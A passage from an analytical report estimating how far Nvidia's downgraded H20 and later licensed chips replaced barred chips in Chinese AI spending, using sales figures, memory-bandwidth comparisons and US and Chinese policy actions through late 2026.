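| 25% of Nvidia's sales | 52% | 11% |
| 30% of Nvidia's sales | 43% | 10% |

The first row assumes that Chinese companies would have ignored the AI boom, which is hard to believe. In every other row, they obtained less than a quarter of the processing capacity they would have had without the limit. The second row is the most useful for a sceptic, because it assumes that the limit did not reduce Chinese spending at all. The $4.13 billion spent on H20s bought 54,200 H100-equivalents, but would have bought about 245,000 if spent on the mix of chips available elsewhere.

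The result also depends on which chips the H20 replaced. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have bought H100s, H200s and B200s in the same proportions as everyone else. If they would have bought only H100s and H200s, at Epoch AI's 2025 average of about $25,600, capacity retention rises from 14% to 22% under the 20% assumption, and from 11% to 17% under the 25% assumption. The 14% and 11% figures measure the effect of all the restrictions on Nvidia's chips. The 22% and 17% figures would measure the effect of barring only the best Hopper chips if Blackwell did not yet exist.

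The price of the H20 matters less. Epoch AI's range for 2025 is $10,000 to $13,000. With spending held at $4.13 billion, Chinese companies could buy 413,000 chips at the lower price or 318,000 at the higher one. Capacity retention would then be between 13% and 16% under the 20% assumption. To match the 2023 peak with the same spending, they would have needed to pay about $9,400 per chip, which is below Epoch AI's range.

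### Who bought H20s, and what for

Companies spent billions of dollars on the H20 even though its processing capacity cost four or five times as much as it did elsewhere. Most of them probably wanted the chip for running finished models, which it does well, rather than for its processing capacity. The biggest known customers, ByteDance and Tencent, need a great many chips for this work because their apps and cloud services have hundreds of millions of users.

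Many Chinese companies also had better chips for training. By the end of 2023 they had bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, with a combined capacity of 154,000 H100-equivalents, more than the capacity of all the H20s they bought in 2024. A company with H800s could keep training on them and add H20s to serve its users. In that case, its H20 purchases are evidence that the H20 could replace the H100 for inference, but little evidence that it could for training. Tencent did train Hunyuan-Large on H20s, however, so the chips were not used only for inference.

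Purchases of domestic chips also give some evidence of what buyers valued in the H20. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 400,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, with a processing capacity of about 140,000 H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's price of $15,000 each, they cost $6 billion. The 963,000 H20s of that year had almost the same capacity, 144,000 H100-equivalents, but cost $11.7 billion. A buyer who wanted only peak processing performance would have chosen Huawei's chip, so the higher spending on the H20 suggests that Chinese companies valued its memory bandwidth, its links or Nvidia's software. But it doesn't prove that they preferred the H20 at these prices, because Huawei may simply have been unable to make more chips. The number of 910Bs is also uncertain. Most analysts put it at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000.

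ByteDance also bought chips from Cambricon, a smaller designer in Beijing. Independent reports cited by Epoch AI put these purchases at about 20,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2024. ByteDance bought more than ten times as many chips from Nvidia, about 230,000 by Omdia's count.

Demand for inference then grew sharply in early 2025. In January DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and published its parameters so that anyone could run it. According to Fortune, DeepSeek's breakthrough reportedly led Chinese companies to buy more H20s. R1 suited the chip in two ways.

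First, such a model writes long answers, so a service that runs it spends more of its time generating text, which is what the H20 does best.

The other is the size of the H20's memory. R1 has 671 billion parameters, like the V3 model on which DeepSeek built it, and at one byte each they take up 671 gigabytes. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80:

8 × 96 = 768 gigabytes in an H20 server

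8 × 80 = 640 gigabytes in an H100 server

One server with eight H20s can therefore hold the whole model, with about 97 gigabytes left for the records of users' conversations. A server with eight H100s has too little memory for the model, so the operator has to connect at least two servers or compress the model further. The H20 was arguably a better product than the H100 for a hospital or a local government that wanted its own copy of R1.

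Nvidia's sales are consistent with a rise in demand after DeepSeek released R1. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the 73 days from 27 January to 9 April 2025, or $63 million per day. Sales in the preceding quarter were also an estimated $4.6 billion, but over 91 days, or $51 million per day. Daily sales therefore grew by about 25%. It is impossible to tell from the totals how much of this growth came from R1, because Chinese companies may also have been stocking up in case the government tightened the rules, a possibility raised by Fortune.

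### The same comparison in memory bandwidth

For buyers who mainly wanted to run models, the comparison should use memory bandwidth. At the peak in 2023, Chinese companies bought 28,400 A800s with 2.0 terabytes per second (TB/s) each and 56,800 H800s with 3.35 TB/s each. In early 2025 they bought 362,400 H20s with 4.0 TB/s each:

28,400 × 2.0 + 56,800 × 3.35 ≈ 247,000 TB/s

362,400 × 4.0 ≈ 1,449,000 TB/s

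Measured this way, quarterly capacity grew almost sixfold instead of shrinking by 18%. On Epoch AI's figures, even the slow first quarter of 2024, at 556,000 TB/s, exceeded the 2023 peak. But if Nvidia sold only 54,000 H20s that quarter, as a 5% share of its sales would imply, the total was 216,000 TB/s, 13% below the peak.

Chinese companies also kept pace with the rest of the world. The calculation counts all the Hopper chips sold elsewhere in early 2025 as H200s, which have 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The B200 has about 8 TB/s.

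| Quarter | Downgraded chips sold (TB/s) | Unrestricted chips sold (TB/s) | Ratio by memory bandwidth | Ratio by processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | 247,000 | 980,000 | 25% | 24% |
| January–March 2025 | 1,449,000 | 5,746,000 | 25% | 3.3% |

The exact match at 25% is a coincidence. If the Hopper chips sold elsewhere were all H100s, the ratio for 2025 would be 28%. But the broad result is robust because of the H20's price. In early 2025, one TB/s of bandwidth cost about $2,850 on an H20 and $4,800 on the mix of chips bought by others. Chinese companies accounted for a smaller share of spending than in 2023 but got more bandwidth per dollar.

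With a price ratio of 0.59, bandwidth retention was about 110% (65% ÷ 0.59) if China would otherwise have bought 20% of Nvidia's chips, and about 88% if it would have bought 25%. Counting the Hopper chips as H100s raises these figures to 120% and 96%. For the same purchases in that quarter, capacity retention in processing performance was 14% and 11% at those two shares.

A real service also needs some processing performance, so the 110% figure is an upper estimate for an inference business that serves many users per chip. It is most accurate for one that serves few users per chip or generates long answers.

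The H20's advantage in bandwidth was also shrinking. At the prices used earlier, a company that spent its whole budget on H20s would have got 249% of the bandwidth that the same money would have bought in H100s. It would have got only 169% of the bandwidth available from the mix of chips on sale elsewhere in early 2025, because the H200 and B200 offered more bandwidth per dollar than the H100. Chinese companies were still getting good value for inference when the government stopped the sales, but less than a year earlier.

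## What happened when the permitted chip was withdrawn or refused

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government stopped sales of the H20, licensed some of them again, and later licensed the much stronger H200. If Chinese companies buy the best chip the US allows, Nvidia's sales to China should have collapsed in April 2025, recovered that autumn and grown well past their old level in 2026. Sales did collapse, but they barely recovered in 2025 and were still far below the predicted level in late 2026, mainly because the Chinese government had also begun to restrict purchases.

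### The H20 stop of April 2025

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips that quarter when the licence requirement of 9 April 2025 stopped exports to China, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders. It took a $4.5 billion charge and expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter.

Adding these amounts together would count some chips twice. The charge is the cost of H20 stock and supplier contracts that Nvidia no longer expected to turn into sales. The $2.5 billion and the $8.0 billion are lost revenue, much of which Nvidia would have earned by delivering the chips it wrote off. Nvidia did not say whether the $8.0 billion includes the orders left over from April, so its estimate of lost revenue up to 27 July is between $8.0 billion and $10.5 billion.

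Orders were growing when sales stopped. Nvidia delivered about $63 million of H20s per day until 9 April. The revenue it lost from 10 April to 27 July comes to between $73 million and $96 million per day, or 17 to 53% more. Nvidia's other compute revenue was $29.6 billion in the quarter to April. Had it stayed at that level, $8.0 billion of H20s would have made up 21% of total compute revenue in the next quarter, within China's historical range of 20 to 25%. Some of this demand was probably stockpiling, and Nvidia, which opposed the restriction, had a reason to show policymakers a large loss.

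The charge also allows a rough estimate of Nvidia's gross margin on the H20. If the written-off stock was meant for the lost orders, it cost Nvidia 43 to 57% of what customers would have paid, which leaves a margin of 43 to 57%, compared with 71.3% across all Nvidia's products that quarter, excluding the charge. The H20's true margin would be higher if some of the stock was meant for orders after July.

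Nvidia wrote off the chips because it expected few customers elsewhere to want them. A company in Europe or the United States could buy an H200 or a B200, so the H20 was worth making only while the rules kept those chips out of China. Nvidia found one large customer outside China, which bought about $650 million of H20s in the quarter to July 2025, and Nvidia reversed $180 million of the charge. At $11,400 each, that is about 57,000 chips, close to the 58,000 implied by Epoch AI's figures for the same quarter.

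### Licences without sales

In July 2025 the US government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences for H20 sales to China to resume. Reuters reported that month that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, because Chinese demand was so strong. In August the government granted licences for some Chinese customers, and American officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue in return. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical issues eased.

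After the licences were granted, Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20 chips. At $11,400 each, that is about 4,400 chips, or about 1% of the roughly 403,500 sold in the quarter before sales stopped, although the chip had not changed.

Beijing's attitude had changed. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including hidden ways to track or disable it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China.

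This guidance is the most likely cause of the missing sales, but there are other possible causes. Companies that had stockpiled H20s in the spring needed fewer in the autumn. Some may have been waiting for Washington to allow something better. In November, Kress told investors that large orders had never arrived, and she blamed geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

None of these explanations accounts well for a 99% fall on its own. Huawei would have had to replace almost every H20 within a few months, which it had been unable to do in the previous year. If buyers had stopped because they had stockpiles, Nvidia would probably not have ordered 300,000 more chips in July, since it was in contact with those buyers. A government instruction can stop purchases that quickly, because the largest buyers depend on regulators for permission to operate.

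### Where the demand went

If Chinese companies could not or would not buy H20s, they could buy domestic chips or other Nvidia products, rent computing capacity abroad, or do without. IDC, a market research firm, counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, which it put at 55% of the market, implying a total of about 4 million. Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million, or 41%, including about 812,000 from Huawei. The other 150,000 or so presumably came from foreign makers such as AMD.

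Nvidia's 55% share is hard to reconcile with the account of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, Huang said that the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of China's AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. The figures differ partly because IDC's year includes the months before 9 April, when H20 sales were at their highest, while Huang was describing the situation afterwards.

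The rest comes from what IDC counts. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia sold about 532,000 H20s in 2025, about 474,000 of them to China. IDC's figure of 2.2 million cards is 4.6 times the China figure. Those cards cannot all have been H20s, because at $11,400 each they would have cost $25 billion. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China was $19.7 billion for all products in fiscal 2026, which covers nearly the same period.

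The same revenue figure limits what the other cards could have cost. Subtracting about $4.65 billion of H20 sales leaves roughly $15.0 billion:

$15.0 billion ÷ 1.73 million other cards ≈ $8,700 per card

The true average must have been well below $8,700, because the $15.0 billion also covered gaming chips, networking equipment and servers that Chinese companies installed abroad. Most of the Nvidia cards IDC counted were therefore probably cheaper than the H20, such as workstation cards and lower-grade data-centre cards. IDC may also have counted some H20s later than Epoch AI did, since a server maker that received chips in December 2024 could have shipped the finished servers in 2025. Cards that reached China through unofficial dealers would not appear in Nvidia's Chinese revenue, so the average price could be higher than this calculation allows.

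A count of cards is a poor guide to computing capacity because it gives a cheap workstation card the same weight as a chip for training large models. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 910B at about 0.35 H100-equivalents. If all 812,000 Huawei chips were of that grade, their combined capacity was about 284,000 H100-equivalents. That is four times the capacity of the H20s sold to China in 2025, and more than the 224,000 H100-equivalents in all the H20s Nvidia ever sold. Huawei had also introduced the 910C, which joins two such processors in one package, so the total was probably higher. However, peak performance overstates what Huawei's chips can do in practice, because their memory, links and software are weaker.

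It is tempting to calculate a diversion ratio from these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 400,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, so IDC's count for 2025 represents an increase of 412,000. H20 sales to China fell from 963,000 to 474,000, a decrease of 489,000:

412,000 ÷ 489,000 = 84%

By this calculation, Huawei picked up five of every six lost H20 sales. By revenue, the ratio is about 97%, with a Huawei chip priced at $15,000 and H20s at each year's central price. But the denominator is too small, because it assumes H20 sales would have stayed at their 2024 level when they were growing. The table shows how the ratio changes with the estimate of lost sales.

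| Estimate of lost H20 sales in 2025 | H20s lost | Diversion ratio to Huawei, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Sales would have matched those of 2024 | 489,000 | 84% |
| Nvidia's higher estimate of losses up to July, $10.5 billion, and none afterwards | 921,000 | 45% |
| $2.5 billion in April, then $8.0 billion per quarter until December | 2,130,000 | 19% |

The numerator is also a problem, because it should include only the Huawei sales that would not have happened if H20s had stayed on the market. Huawei may already have been selling every chip it could make in 2024. If that was still true in 2025, its sales grew because its factories made more chips, not because H20 sales stopped. The stop would have changed which customers got Huawei chips, but not how many the country had.

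IDC's figures are therefore consistent with any diversion ratio to Huawei from zero to over 80%. IDC also uses its own definition of a shipment, and the 2024 count came from a different firm. The figures do show that by 2025 domestic makers could supply cards in quantities comparable to Nvidia's. That made it easier for Beijing to discourage H20 purchases, because Chinese companies could meet part of their needs from domestic makers.

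### A much better chip

The H200 should have been far more attractive than the H20, with 6.7 times the processing performance and 20% more memory bandwidth for roughly twice the price. The US government agreed in late 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 began reviewing applications case by case. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they had to pass through the United States and incur a 25% tariff there before going on to China. In May Reuters reported that the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

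The H20's record can be used to predict these sales. In its last quarter before the stop, the H20 brought in 11.8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, and the same share of that would have been $12.7 billion. One would expect more revenue than this because the chip on offer was better.

Actual sales of licensed Hopper products were $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is 19% of the prediction and 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If China would have accounted for 20 to 25% of that revenue without limits, these sales were about 9 to 11% of what it would have spent.

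The $2.4 billion bought more processing capacity than Chinese companies had bought in the first quarter of 2025, when, on Epoch AI's figures, they spent $4.1 billion on 54,200 H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's 2025 average price of about $25,600 for H100s and H200s, $2.4 billion pays for about 94,000 H200s, each of which counts as one H100-equivalent. Even at $35,000 each, it pays for about 69,000. Spending fell by about 40%, while the capacity bought rose by between a quarter and three-quarters. The reverse happened when the companies moved from the H800 to the H20.

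The obstacle was Chinese import approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips legally sent there should already have had a US licence. Beijing had let in only small quantities. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months.

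The stockpile of 600,000 chips has 2.7 times the processing capacity of all the H20s ever sold. That is also more than the 460,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for all of China's earlier legal imports of foreign AI chips. The stockpile's total memory bandwidth is about 2.9 million terabytes per second, roughly half the H20 total.

The figure of 600,000 H200s is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,600 each, the chips would be worth about $15 billion, more than six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may have sold some of them in earlier quarters, other companies in the supply chain may have been holding chips that no Chinese customer had yet paid for, or the two sources may have overstated the number. The later AsiaOne report repeats the figure from the earlier one, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

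Prices also support the broad picture of unmet demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If companies had lost interest in the chip, its price would have fallen. The figure comes from a single Reuters source, and part of the rise may reflect higher hardware costs everywhere. But a threefold increase, despite a large stock just across the border, is what one would expect if import approvals, rather than chips, were scarce.

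### What Beijing was willing to admit

Chinese officials treated H200 purchases for training differently from those for inference. According to AsiaOne, the technology publication The Information reported in July 2026 that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they might buy limited quantities for training. Total approvals could come to fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

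Even if companies had used all 200,000 approvals, they would have spent about $5 billion, 40% of the prediction for a single quarter. At least three times as many chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong as Beijing was prepared to let in.

Chinese companies had bought the H20 mainly to run finished models. In 2026 officials tried to reserve much of that work for domestic chips and to admit foreign ones for training, where domestic chips lag further behind. A company that wanted H200s to run finished models might therefore have bought a Huawei chip it considered worse, so its purchase would be weak evidence of which chip it preferred.

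On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Kress, by then its interim chief executive, said that the company had no current plans for further shipments and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne notes that she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the halt came despite American approval.

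Nvidia may have stopped sending H200s because hundreds of thousands were already waiting at the border. It may also have wanted its manufacturing capacity for newer products, which were selling quickly, or the politics may have become too uncertain for a business that needs months to turn an order into a finished chip. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Whatever the reason, the halt is not evidence that Chinese companies no longer wanted the chip.

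### A rush for workstation cards

While H200s waited in Hong Kong, Chinese companies were trying to buy huge numbers of a much weaker product, the RTX PRO 5500. It is a graphics card for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and designers use, and its performance is low enough to comply with the US rules. In September 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies how many they planned to buy, and signalled that it might allow the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).

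By 20 October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, BNN Bloomberg reports. The orders were worth over $35 billion, about twice Nvidia's combined H20 sales from 2024 and 2025. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards. Nvidia responded by blaming "outdated" export curbs, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

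At face value, this is the clearest case of substitution in the record. The best data-centre chips were illegal, and Beijing was restricting the next best. Within weeks of an encouraging signal, companies had ordered the most capable product that both governments seemed ready to allow, even though Nvidia had not designed it for large clusters of servers.

But these orders may not all become purchases, because Nvidia could reportedly make no more than three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. One source told Reuters that the company's partners might receive only 5 to 10% of what they had requested. For the three large companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth about $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* describes a later report that Nvidia could fill just 1% of the total, or about $0.7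 billion.

Customers who expect a shortage also have a reason to order more than they need. If a company wants 100,000 cards and thinks it will receive 10% of its order, it should order a million:

order = cards wanted ÷ share of the order that the customer expects to receive

Orders for three million cards could therefore reflect real demand for three million, or for only 300,000 if the companies expected to receive 10% of what they ordered. To tell which is closer, we would need to know what Nvidia told its customers before they ordered and whether they could cancel without paying, but nobody has reported either. The orders are good evidence that Chinese companies will accept a weaker Nvidia product when their government lets them, but we can't use them to estimate spending retention.

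### American limits on rented capacity

Another way for Chinese companies to use chips they could not import was to rent them in data centres abroad. Nvidia and the US government both acted against this in November 2026. Nvidia set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

A new US rule took effect on 19 November, two days after Nvidia announced the halt. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau behind the earlier chip rules, said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing capacity to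 companies headquartered in China. The bureau set the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, counting linked data centres together.

Dividing by each chip's TPP shows how small a data centre that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s or H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 5,070 H20s

An H800 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so a foreign data centre could rent a Chinese company a cluster little more than a third the size of DeepSeek's 2,048-chip cluster before the exporter needed a licence. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the United States.

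A Chinese company that rented Blackwell servers in Malaysia had less need to import H200s, so some of the $10.3 billion gap between predicted and actual H200 sales may reflect spending at foreign data centres rather than on Huawei chips. If the new rule ends such rentals, demand for imports should rise, but whether purchases also rise will depend on Beijing.

### Two governments and one sales figure

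Events in 2025 and 2026 nearly separate the effect of a chip's quality from the effect of permission. The H20 was the same chip before the stop and after the August licences, and the main change was Beijing's position. The H200 was a much better chip, and Beijing restricted it too, though less completely.

| Quarter | Chip that Washington allowed | Beijing's position | Nvidia's sales of it to China |
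|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | H20, without a licence until 9 April | Companies could generally buy | $4.6 billion |
| August–October 2025 | H20, with a licence | Officials advised against buying | About $50 million |
| August–October 2026 | H200 and other Hopper products, with a licence | Limited imports, preferably for training | $2.4 billion |

The H20 sold almost twice as well with Beijing's consent as the more powerful H200 did under Beijing's limits. The gap is even wider as a share of Nvidia's total data-centre revenue, which nearly tripled between the first and last quarters in the table. Chip quality still mattered. Under Chinese restrictions, the H200 brought in nearly 50 times as much as the H20 had a year earlier, though some of that increase may reflect a change in Beijing's policy as well as a preference for the better chip.

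Beijing's policy is partly a judgement about quality. Officials discouraged purchases of the H20, which domestic chips could partly replace, and later admitted some H200s for training, which domestic chips could not do as well. The government behaved here like a large customer comparing products. But it also considered things that a company buying servers would mostly ignore, such as dependence on American suppliers and the growth of China's own chip industry. A better or cheaper American chip might even make the government more restrictive, if officials thought it would take sales from domestic makers.

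A sales figure can therefore reveal no more than the tightest of several limits:

purchases = the smallest of (what buyers want at the price, what the seller's government allows, what the buyer's government allows, what the maker can supply)

Before April 2025, Chinese companies could buy as many H20s as they wanted, except during the supply problems of early 2024, so sales mostly reflected demand. In the autumn of 2025 and again in 2026, sales instead reflected how many chips Beijing would permit. Deliveries of the RTX PRO 5500 will depend on how many Nvidia can make.

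Ignoring the Chinese government's intervention leads to badly wrong estimates. In the quarter to October 2025, H20 sales of $50 million were 0.1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Dividing by a historical share of 20% gives a spending retention of 0.5%, against 67% two quarters earlier. If the lower figure measured preference, it would mean that Chinese companies had suddenly decided the H20 was nearly worthless to them. The estimates of 54 to 67% from early 2025 better indicate how willing buyers were to accept the H20, but they predict actual purchases only when the buyers' own government does not intervene.

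## Separating substitution from hoarding, growth and other sources of supply

The estimate that the H20 retained 54 to 67% of Chinese spending assumes that companies bought the chips for immediate use, that China would have kept its old share of Nvidia's sales, and that buyers had no other way to get better chips. All three assumptions are partly wrong. Fear of a ban made companies buy early, which makes the H20 look more popular than it was. Market growth also makes it look more popular if an analyst compares H20 sales with spending in an earlier year. Smuggled and rented chips make it look less popular, because a company that could still get H100s needed fewer H20s.

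### Buying ahead of a ban

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says After Report Chinese Firms* (Qian, 2023) reports that experts saw fear of tighter American rules as one motive, since new controls generally did not apply to confirmed orders. Nvidia replied that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead.

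Chinese orders for 2024 exceeded $5 billion by the end of October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). This total probably includes the earlier $4 billion. Nvidia had already filled its orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the new rule took effect in mid-November. But the government applied the rule immediately, so most of those orders presumably never became sales.

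The orders were not especially large for a year's supply. Chinese companies spent $2.04 billion on A800s and H800s in the third quarter of 2023. At that rate, $5 billion would have covered about seven months, and the market was growing quickly. That supports Nvidia's explanation. Fear of new rules may have made companies order sooner, but the amounts are not evidence that they ordered far more than they could use.

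Stockpiling also could have had only a limited effect on the 2023 estimates, which count deliveries rather than orders. In the extreme case, the companies stockpiled the whole $1 billion of A800s and would not otherwise have bought them. Spending retention for the year from October 2022 to September 2023 would then fall from 93% to 71% if China would have bought 20% of Nvidia's chips, and from 75% to 57% if it would have bought 25%. The true effect was probably much smaller, because Epoch AI's sales table shows only about $1.1 billion of A800 sales in all of 2023.

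The rush in early 2025 was larger. The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, ahead of a possible ban. In the previous fiscal year, Nvidia's revenue from China for all products was $17 billion. At $11,400 each, $16 billion would pay for about 1.4 million H20s, nearly as many as Nvidia ever sold to China.

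Nvidia's accounts make the report credible. The H20s it delivered in the quarter to April, the orders it could not ship and the revenue it expected to lose in the next quarter total $15.1 billion, if they do not overlap. Nvidia delivered $4.6 billion of that, less than a third of what customers had ordered.

Companies ordered H20s both because they feared a ban and because demand for DeepSeek's models was rising, including, according to Fortune (2025), among smaller companies in healthcare and education. These motives have different implications for substitution because a company that buys H20s to serve new users will probably need more later, while one that buys them for fear of a ban will need fewer once it has its stock. Sales in the second half of 2025 might have shown which motive was stronger, but the licence requirement stopped them before then.

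### Averaging over longer periods

Suppose a company uses 100 chips per quarter and expects a ban within three months. It buys 300 chips now and none in the next two quarters. If it would have used 100 of the better chip per quarter, the first quarter alone gives a retention of 300%. Over all three quarters, purchases average 100 chips per quarter and retention is 100%. The average is accurate because it covers both the period when the company built up its stock and the period when it used it.

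The same adjustment works for the $16 billion of orders, but it requires guessing how long the buyers expected the chips to last. The table spreads the orders over different periods, assuming Nvidia's other compute revenue stayed at $29.6 billion per quarter.

| Months of use the orders were meant to cover | H20 spending per quarter | Spending retention (20% / 25% assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $16.0 billion | 175% / 140% |
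| 6 | $8.0 billion | 106% / 85% |
| 9 | $5.3 billion | 76% / 61% |
| 12 | $4.0 billion | 60% / 48% |

If the companies were ordering for nine months to a year, their orders imply about the same retention as the deliveries did. The three-month row is hard to believe because it would mean Chinese companies wanted far more of a downgraded chip than they had ever bought of better ones. The orders may also include chips that customers never expected to receive, so even the lower estimates could be too high.

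Deliveries need less correction because the rush in early 2025 and the early stop to sales roughly cancelled out. Nvidia sold more H20s per day than in the previous quarter, but only until 9 April. Its sales came to about $4.6 billion, roughly what a full quarter at the previous rate would have brought in. Averaging the five fiscal quarters from February 2024 to April 2025, using the H20 sales implied by Nvidia's accounts, gives spending retention of 66% or 53%, compared with 67% or 54% for the last quarter alone.

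Averaging purchases over a period cannot remove stockpiling that continued throughout it. Averaging also fails if the period ends just as the ban begins, because it then leaves out the months in which companies would have used up their stock. Adding the months after April 2025 would not help, since the ban reduced purchases in those months whether or not companies had chips in storage.

### Allowing for growth

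In the first quarter of 2025, Chinese companies spent twice as much on downgraded chips as at the earlier peak in the third quarter of 2023. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of all AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grew 3.3-fold per year from 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1.

At that rate, capacity sold per quarter would grow about sixfold in the year and a half between the two quarters (3.3 to the power of 1.5). To keep pace, Chinese companies would have had to raise their purchases from 65,700 H100-equivalents to about 394,000. They bought 54,200 through the H20:

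54,200 ÷ 394,000 ≈ 14%

The range for the growth rate gives an estimate of 10 to 19%, which is consistent with the earlier capacity retention estimates of 11 to 14%. This calculation uses growth across all major chip designers, including Google and Amazon, and needs no assumption about prices. It is only partly independent of the earlier estimates because both use Epoch AI's sales figures.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and their share had declined over time. The figure includes Huawei chips but not smuggled ones. H20 revenue could therefore double while China's share shrank.

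The estimate of retention depends on how much Chinese companies would have spent in this growing market. A fixed-spending counterfactual assumes they would have kept spending the same amount each quarter. A fixed-share counterfactual assumes they would have kept the same share of Nvidia's sales, so their spending would have grown with everyone else's. The table applies both counterfactuals to the five quarters from January 2024 to March 2025, when Chinese companies spent $15.9 billion on H20s and obtained about 198,000 H100-equivalents.

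| Assumption about China without the limit | Spending without the limit | Spending retention | Capacity retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed spending, at the average for October 2022 to September 2023 | $5.3 billion | 300% | 86% |
| Fixed spending, at the 2023 peak | $10.2 billion | 155% | 44% |
| Fixed share of 20% | $25.3 billion | 63% | 18% |
| Fixed share of 25% | $31.6 billion | 50% | 14% |

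Spending retention varies sixfold across the table, although the sales figures are the same in every row. Capacity retention stays below 100% throughout, even in the rows that assume no growth in Chinese spending.

The fixed-spending method can count growth as substitution. Buyers outside China faced no limit and had nothing to substitute, but their spending on Nvidia's unrestricted chips rose from $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2023 to an average of $22.1 billion per quarter over the H20 period. The method would put their "retention" at 262%, which reflects only growth.

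Dividing China's 155% by other buyers' 262% removes the growth common to both groups and leaves about 59%. This is close to the 63% in the fixed-share row, as expected, because China's share in the base quarter was about 19.5%. The two differ slightly because this calculation leaves purchases outside China unchanged, while in the table any extra chips for China would have come from other buyers.

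A fixed share is therefore the better assumption, but it may somewhat overstate what China would have bought, because American companies were expanding so fast. If China's share would have fallen to 15% without export limits, spending retention was 84% and capacity retention 24%. These are reasonable upper limits for a reader who doubts that Chinese companies would have kept up with American ones.

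### Chips that the sales record misses

Some companies obtained barred chips despite the rules, or used them in data centres outside China. Nvidia's Chinese sales figures exclude both sources of supply, so the available figures for them are estimates with wide ranges.

*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk estimates the computing capacity smuggled in 2025 and the capacity that Chinese companies could access through data centres abroad.

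| Source | What it covers | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled in 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000 to 419,000 |
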